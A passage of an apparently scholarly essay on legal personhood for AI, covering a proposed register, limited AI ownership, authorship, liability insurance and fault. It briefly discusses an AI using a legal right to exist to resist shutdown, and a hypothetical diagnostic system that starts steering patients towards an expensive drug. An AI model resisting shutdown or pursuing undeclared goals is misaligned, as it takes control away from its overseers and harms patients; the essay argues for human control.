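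A human agent who exceeded their authority would have to pay this compensation personally. For an AI, Księżak and Wojtczak leave lawmakers to choose among three possible sources: the AI's own assets, an insurer, or a person such as the user, provider or producer.

An order for €9,000 worth of ugly chairs would bind the firm in either version. The authors give the example of a refrigerator that buys wine for Friday night just after its user has decided to go out. The purchase stands, because people who have an AI do their shopping must accept an occasional unwanted purchase.

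The rule for acts outside the register seems too harsh. The supplier's rights depend on where the spending limit was recorded, and because the order is void, either side can back out. If the price of desks rises before delivery, the supplier can abandon an order that the firm would have kept. Księżak and Wojtczak even write that an AI acting outside its entry should be "eliminated physically", which is disproportionate for an overspend of €2,000. They consider milder rules, including treating the AI as an agent without authority, but reject them because people would no longer be sure who was responsible for the AI. Letting the firm ratify the order would create less uncertainty than they fear, since both sides would know by the deadline whether the order was binding.

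### A budget and a name, but no right to exist

Księżak and Wojtczak favour limited ownership for AI over unlimited ownership or a complete ban. A refrigerator might own "only money to a certain amount and only for buying food". A self-driving car might own enough to pay its insurance premium. Lawmakers could forbid an AI to own land, cap the value of its property or require permission for certain purchases.

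These limits respond to the fear that machines that never sleep will outcompete people, accumulate wealth and eventually buy their freedom, as some Roman slaves did. An AI could spend money only on its registered purpose, so it could not save up for anything else. A company, by contrast, can give money to charity, and the most serious consequence is that its members object afterwards.

The authors are equally strict about what they call personal interests. In continental private law, these are interests such as health, reputation and a name, which the law protects against other individuals. People have them by default, but an AI would have only those that the law expressly granted. Księżak and Wojtczak exclude:

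- **Existence.** Authorised people must always be able to switch an AI off or destroy its code, however useful it is. It has no biological life to protect, and human safety requires control.
- **Integrity.** An AI has no claim to keep its code unchanged and no power to rewrite it. It feels no pain when somebody damages it, so any loss is a loss of property, normally its owner's.
- **Replication.** Software can copy itself without limit, so people must decide whether and when it may do so.
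- **Freedom, free speech and privacy.** A free AI could come to dominate people economically and then politically. People could also use an AI's free speech to manipulate others, or to avoid responsibility for what their chatbot said. Privacy would make AI more opaque, and they consider opacity a defect.

They allow an AI an identity, which includes the right to use its own name or symbol and not to have other systems' products attributed to it. They would probably add a good reputation. The law protects a company's reputation, even though a company cannot feel insulted, because false beliefs about it harm people who deal with it. The same could be true of an AI that gives medical advice. Authorship is the other interest they accept.

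The safety argument for the exclusions is strong because a right to exist would give an AI, or somebody claiming to speak for it, a legal way to resist shutdown. This argument is stronger for capable systems than for refrigerators. The argument from consciousness is more fragile because it depends on what machines are like now.

People who depend on an AI might still be able to protect it. If a care robot has spent months adapting to a suicidal patient, resetting it could endanger the patient's life. Księżak and Wojtczak think the patient, not the robot, might then have a right to stop the owner from resetting it. They compare this with a hospital that keeps a leased ventilator running after the lease expires because a patient needs it to breathe.

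They write that AI has no interests of its own, and that its ownership only serves human interests. If so, its rights may not really be rights. On an influential theory defended by the philosopher Joseph Raz, a right protects some aspect of its holder's well-being. On that theory the refrigerator has no rights, and its "ownership" of the food budget is a convenient way of describing what people may do with some money. That may be enough for private law, which treats companies in much the same way, but it makes the scheme considerably less radical than the phrase "AI as an owner" suggests.

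### An author who earns nothing

On copyright, Księżak and Wojtczak first ask what counts as a work, then who its author is. They define a work as something new and unique that people value. AI already makes such things, so they consider it an author in fact and think it should be one in law. Other scholars would give the copyright to the software's user or creators, or leave the works free for everyone to use.

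The authors separate two things that copyright usually combines. The AI would have the right to be named as author, which its current owner could enforce. The right to the income could go elsewhere, and they offer three ways of using AI's output to help human artists:

- a general tax on the use of AI, which would cover creative systems too;
- a special levy on creative AI or its works, with the proceeds going to existing human creators;
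- a national or international foundation that would own the economic rights in AI works, in whole or in part, and spend the income on new human art.

They worry that machines will produce works faster than any person can and push artists out of the market. They also worry that people will falsely claim to have made AI works if those works have no protection.

Księżak and Wojtczak's proposals about money are better than their case for AI authorship. A levy could support painters whether or not the law calls an AI an author, and they concede that these mechanisms would make the question "almost indifferent from a legal point of view". A duty to label AI-made works would also deal with false claims of authorship, without giving the AI anything. Their remaining argument, that the law should describe the facts accurately, has some force, but lawyers already accept many useful fictions.

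### The register that Europe has

The European Union's AI Act also provides for a register. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which Księżak and Wojtczak discuss, required providers to enter high-risk systems and their intended purposes in a public database before putting the systems on the market. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps a database for high-risk systems. The database is for oversight, and an entry doesn't give a system the capacity to own anything or make a contract. The Act also doesn't make a contract void because an entry is missing. The law firm's purchasing agent would normally not be in the database, since the high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

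Księżak and Wojtczak found the proposal too narrow because they regard every AI system as potentially high-risk. They also noticed that it was close to their own idea. The intended purpose of an automated trading system is to make trades, so a lawmaker would only have to add that registering this purpose gives the system the legal capacity to make them. But this would turn a product-safety database into a source of legal status, and the EU has shown no interest in doing that.

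### Is a company the right model?

*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* gives the book some support. It finds that nothing in the nature of present-day AI requires treating it as a legal subject, but accepts that narrow forms of personality may be useful for particular classes of system. It arrives at roughly the same position as punctual subjectivity without using Wojtczak's criterion of social presence, which suggests that the design hardly needs the criterion. The refrigerator's register entry can be based on what it needs in order to buy food, without asking whether it is part of the family.

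Alexander and colleagues object to this whole way of thinking, at least for some future systems. They distinguish two kinds of legal person. "Fictional" persons, such as companies, are devices that lawmakers create to organise relations between people, and lawmakers can also abolish them. The word comes from the Latin for "made" and doesn't mean that companies are imaginary. The law recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, because of what they are. They exist whether or not any law mentions them, so lawmakers could not abolish a human being by deleting an entry in the birth register.

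On this view, nothing can belong to both kinds, and a fictional person is never the same thing as the object it concerns. Alexander and colleagues say that when a river gets legal personality, the person is really an organisation with rights and duties relating to the river. If a refrigerator were registered, the legal subject would presumably be an arrangement among its user, provider and suppliers, and the refrigerator itself would remain a thing.

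Alexander and colleagues think the corporate model is wrong for AI systems that become sufficiently advanced, individual and human-like. People may want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and a status designed to manage liability doesn't suit any of these cases. Such systems might need what the United Nations calls legal identity, which brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues worry that without a suitable status, judges will make contradictory rulings and the law as a whole will become incoherent.

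This is a weak objection to the purchasing agent. Alexander and colleagues allow that the law may be able to handle today's difficult cases while treating AI as an object, which suggests that an agent buying office supplies doesn't need legal identity. It is a stronger objection to using the register for everything, including companions. Księżak and Wojtczak can reply that they wrote about narrow AI, and they accept that conscious AI would mean a "complete U-turn", with the discussion starting again from the beginning. Elsewhere, however, they say that AI must not have freedom "either now or in the future", which is inconsistent with reopening the discussion.

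## Who pays when an AI causes harm

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" that would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament was worried about what lawyers call a liability gap. If a robot learns from experience and injures somebody in a way nobody could foresee, its maker, owner and user may all have been careful, in which case none of them has to pay under ordinary fault-based rules. Chesterman notes that scholars and law reform bodies have proposed some form of legal personality for driverless cars for much the same reason.

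In a 2018 open letter to the Commission, experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics argued that the Parliament had overestimated robots, partly under the influence of science fiction, and that no existing model of legal personality suited robots. Księżak and Wojtczak cite the letter as an example of "emotional protests". This is unfair, since they make the same complaint about science fiction when they criticise the Parliament for relying on Asimov.

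The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already made the legal case against electronic persons in 2017. Like Wojtczak, they think lawmakers confer legal personality and can confer only parts of it. But they would not confer it on AI, because people would use robots to shield themselves from liability and a robot with no money cannot pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that punishment could not hurt an AI, because it has no human-like body or feelings.

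Their main cautionary example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the states did not owe the money, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council. This can happen when lawmakers create a new kind of legal person without deciding who must pay if it cannot. The states could have prevented this by accepting liability for the Council's debts when they founded it.

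### Wojtczak's answer to the charge of shielding companies

Wojtczak takes her version of the objection from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reports a common warning that legal personhood should not let AI developers and users "outsource and escape responsibility". If a company could turn its delivery robots into separate legal persons, it might keep the profits while anyone injured by a robot had to sue a robot with no money. The company would then have less reason to be careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* compares this to setting up a subsidiary in a foreign country.

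Wojtczak thinks lawmakers can disregard the warning, for three reasons. One is that they already have suitable tools. They could require an AI to have its own funds, contributed by those who benefit from the AI, as in a limited liability partnership. They could make insurance compulsory, with a premium that depends on how often the AI fails. Or they could make whoever has to maintain the AI liable for its failures.

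The partnership is an odd model, because limited liability exists so that the partners don't have to pay when the partnership's money runs out. Insurance is much better, because injured people get paid even if the AI owns nothing, and higher premiums give buyers a reason to avoid accident-prone systems. But compulsory motor insurance already does this for cars, which are not legal persons. Making the maintainer liable would also work, but only because it puts the liability back on a human or a company.

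Wojtczak also argues that AI is less fallible than people, so she expects fewer claims in some fields, especially as European rules require AI to be safe and explainable by default. Even if she is right, this doesn't help the people AI still injures. She also treats the accident rate as fixed, but it depends partly on how much makers spend on safety, and therefore on whether they have to pay for accidents. Explainability may also be difficult to achieve in practice, for technical, legal, economic and cognitive reasons that Księżak and Wojtczak give in the book. They even suggest that a jury of sworn experts, instead of a judge, could decide whether an AI caused a loss.

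Her remaining reply is that the bundle theory lets lawmakers limit an AI's rights and duties to those that are acceptable, useful and safe. This should reassure anyone who fears that a robot allowed to own a bank account will soon be allowed to vote, but it does little to address Hildebrandt's worry that a harmless-sounding duty to pay compensation could let the manufacturer escape liability.

Wojtczak claims that injured people would benefit too. At present they may have to work out how liability is divided among a producer, a user, a trainer and a data provider. If the AI were liable, they could sue one entity. This would help, because suing several parties that blame each other is slow and expensive. But lawmakers could achieve the same result by making one of those parties liable for the whole loss and letting it recover money from the others.

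AI personhood shields others from liability only if the AI's liability replaces theirs. In that case, injured people have nobody to turn to when the AI's money runs out. If the AI only pays first, and its maker or operator owes the rest, injured people can usually sue a single defendant, and they lose nothing when the AI can't pay in full. Księżak and Wojtczak mention joint and backup liability as possibilities, but Wojtczak should have insisted on one of them in her article.

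### Ten thousand robots and one defect

Insurance works best when accidents are independent of each other. Suppose 10,000 delivery robots are each a legal person, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of causing a €100,000 loss. The expected loss per robot is €200 a year, so that is a fair premium before the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer collects €2 million a year and expects about 20 accidents, which would cost it the same amount. Some years will be worse, but more than 35 accidents should happen less than once in a thousand years, so an insurer with a few million euros in reserve is fairly safe.

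Now suppose all the robots run on the same AI model, and a faulty update makes each one cause a €100,000 loss in the same week. The losses total €1 billion, or 500 years of premiums. The insurer goes bankrupt, and most of the injured people get little or nothing.

In November 2026 Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank published an economic argument about such problems. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it would still leave owners and developers enough reason to take care.

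One difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a firm has 100 robots and €1 million to cover claims. If the firm itself is liable, someone who suffers a €100,000 loss can recover all of it. If the firm makes each robot a separate legal person with €10,000, the total is still €1 million, but the injured person can recover only €10,000. Grouping the robots in threes would raise this to just €30,000.

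If 10,000 robots shared a model and each had €10,000, there would be €100 million to pay for a loss of €1 billion. The other €900 million would fall on the victims unless the developer had to pay. Zucca compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans to investors and so has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who never chose to invest and cannot price the risk. Lenders typically have to keep at least 5% of the risk, which here would be €45 million of the unpaid loss. By Zucca's reasoning, the developer should bear nearly all of the €900 million, or the full €1 billion if nobody else can observe its work on safety.

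Rules on insurers' capital don't necessarily help. A common standard requires an insurer to hold enough money to survive 99.5% of years, so the insurer can leave out losses that happen less than once in 200 years. If the faulty update has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about once in 500 years, the insurer doesn't have to hold any capital against it, and a developer who halved that chance wouldn't reduce the capital the insurer needs.

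This damages Wojtczak's case more than the general complaint about shields does, because it undermines her best remedy, insurance priced by failure rate. An insurer that sees nine years without an accident learns very little about a defect that hasn't appeared yet. But Zucca doesn't reject AI personhood outright, and thinks limited liability could work if the law added together the liability of entities under common control, and if developers had to pay for defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose. Regulators would also have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create. The register that Księżak and Wojtczak propose might help identify who is behind each robot. They also look favourably on a public compensation fund, but someone would still have to provide the €1 billion.

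### Can an AI be at fault?

Most proposals for AI liability rely on strict liability, under which somebody has to pay for damage even if nobody did anything wrong. Księżak and Wojtczak think this is enough for now, although it will sometimes be unfair. They expect it to apply in most cases even if the AI itself becomes liable.

One of their examples is a hospital that replaces a surgeon with a safer robot. Suppose the surgeon injures ten patients in a thousand, three of them through carelessness, while the robot injures five. If the hospital is liable only for the surgeon's carelessness but strictly liable for the robot, it has to compensate three of the surgeon's patients but all five of the robot's, so the safer choice costs it more. They also imagine one delivery robot destroying another, and see no good reason for strict liability when both robots were working under the same conditions.

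They therefore want a way to treat an AI as culpable without claiming that it has a guilty mind. They borrow the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's view that responsibility is a contract between people, not a property of a brain, and they point out that courts already find companies at fault. In one example, three directors vote on whether to strengthen a building. One votes yes, one votes no and one abstains, so the motion fails and the building collapses. The company is at fault because of its voting rules as well as its directors' choices.

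For an AI, the terms of this contract would come from its register entry. The law would presume that the AI performs its declared function and no other, and that it does so as effectively as the entry promises. People could then try to prove otherwise:

- If the AI pursued a different function, it acted with intent.
- If it performed its function badly, it was negligent, unless the cause was something that neither the AI nor its author could influence, such as the available data, or was the injured person's own behaviour.

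Suppose a system is registered to find 95% of pneumonia cases in chest X-rays. If it starts steering patients towards an expensive drug, it acts with intent. If it finds only 80% of cases, it is negligent, unless the only available images were too blurred.

Proof that somebody had hacked the AI would also count as proof of intent. This is a strange use of "intent", and it could hurt victims, because liability insurers commonly refuse to cover damage the insured caused on purpose. Lawmakers would have to make sure victims got paid anyway.

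Compared with strict liability, the scheme adds a public standard of care for each system. This standard can apply before any damage occurs, so a hospital might end its contract over a negligent AI even if its doctors had caught every mistake. But under product liability law, courts can already test whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and they can apply this test to the manufacturer without blaming the machine. The standard also depends on who writes the entry, since the same machine would be blameless if its provider had promised that it would find only 80% of cases. Księżak and Wojtczak reply that administrative law would set limits on these standards. Regulators would then decide much of what the standards require.

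They argue that a doctor who chooses a certified AI, installs its updates and follows the instructions should not be at fault when it makes a mistake, but that a doctor who refuses to use a better AI might be. They even consider it irrational for a more fallible human to check the AI's decisions. This goes too far, because a doctor who makes more mistakes overall may still catch some of the AI's. If users don't pay, the AI's fund, its insurer or its maker has to, which makes the AI's own money more important.

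### Does compensation require a new legal person?

In *Discussions on granting legal personality to artificial intelligence*, Pałka (2025) asks only whether legal personality for AI would work in practice. Like Wojtczak, she considers only a partial status, though she warns that its exact content is hard to define. She challenges three supposed benefits: closing liability gaps, attributing an AI's declarations to a human, and letting AI hold copyright. She concludes that these aims are either not worth pursuing or achievable by simpler, proven means.

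Pałka is right about compensation, because insurance, strict liability and compensation funds can all work without making an AI a legal subject. Wojtczak gives no example of an injured person who would be paid only if the AI were a legal subject. The nearest case would be an AI with no owner, and Księżak and Wojtczak themselves propose special guarantee funds for that.

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute raise a broader objection. They consider both whether AI systems could be "juristic persons" like companies and the separate question of whether they deserve human-like rights. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including those it would gain through companies run only by machines, would lead down a slippery slope to a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. They want natural persons to stay in control of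 AI. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use the systems to avoid liability.

Hoel and Aguirre's call for registration is close to Księżak and Wojtczak's. Both pairs want to keep humans answerable, but Księżak and Wojtczak also want to give the AI a limited legal capacity, and one register could serve both purposes.

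The slippery slope argument is harder to judge. US judges gradually extended constitutional rights such as free speech to companies, which is some evidence for it. But they did so partly by interpreting broad constitutional language. A statute that listed an AI's few rights and avoided the word "person" would give judges less room to add more.

### What lawmakers have done

In October 2020 the European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons and proposed instead that operators, those who control the risk, should be liable, much as car owners are. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable up to fixed limits and would have needed insurance. Other operators would have had to prove they were not at fault. Księżak and Wojtczak think it unjust for operators to bear the risk of systems that the state controls so strictly. This objection is weak, since a drug company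 can be liable even for a drug that regulators have approved.

The Parliament's text never became law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, after what *Beyond Personhood* (2025) describes as sustained resistance from industry.

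The other proposal became the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This addresses part of Zucca's concern, because a developer can be liable for a defect in its model that affects many products. But only human beings can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that loses money because of its purchasing agent cannot. The directive also does not require a developer to have €1 billion available.

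Some US states have ruled out AI personhood. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho passed the first such law in 2022 and Utah followed in 2024. The Idaho law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and the Utah law also denies it to land, weather and plants. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with a ban by 2026.

Kentucky may join them. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be a shield from criminal liability. The bill is still a proposal, as the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. It concerns crime, not compensation, and may not change much, because people who commit crimes with a tool are usually already responsible for them.

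Bans like these may not stop an AI from running a company. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the US law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing laws on limited liability companies already allow an operating agreement to give legal effect to an algorithm's actions. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a similar type of entity that an AI agent would run alone. Since the legal person would be the company and not the AI, a law that only denied personhood to AI might not apply. Such a company might still have only €10,000 to compensate the people it injured.
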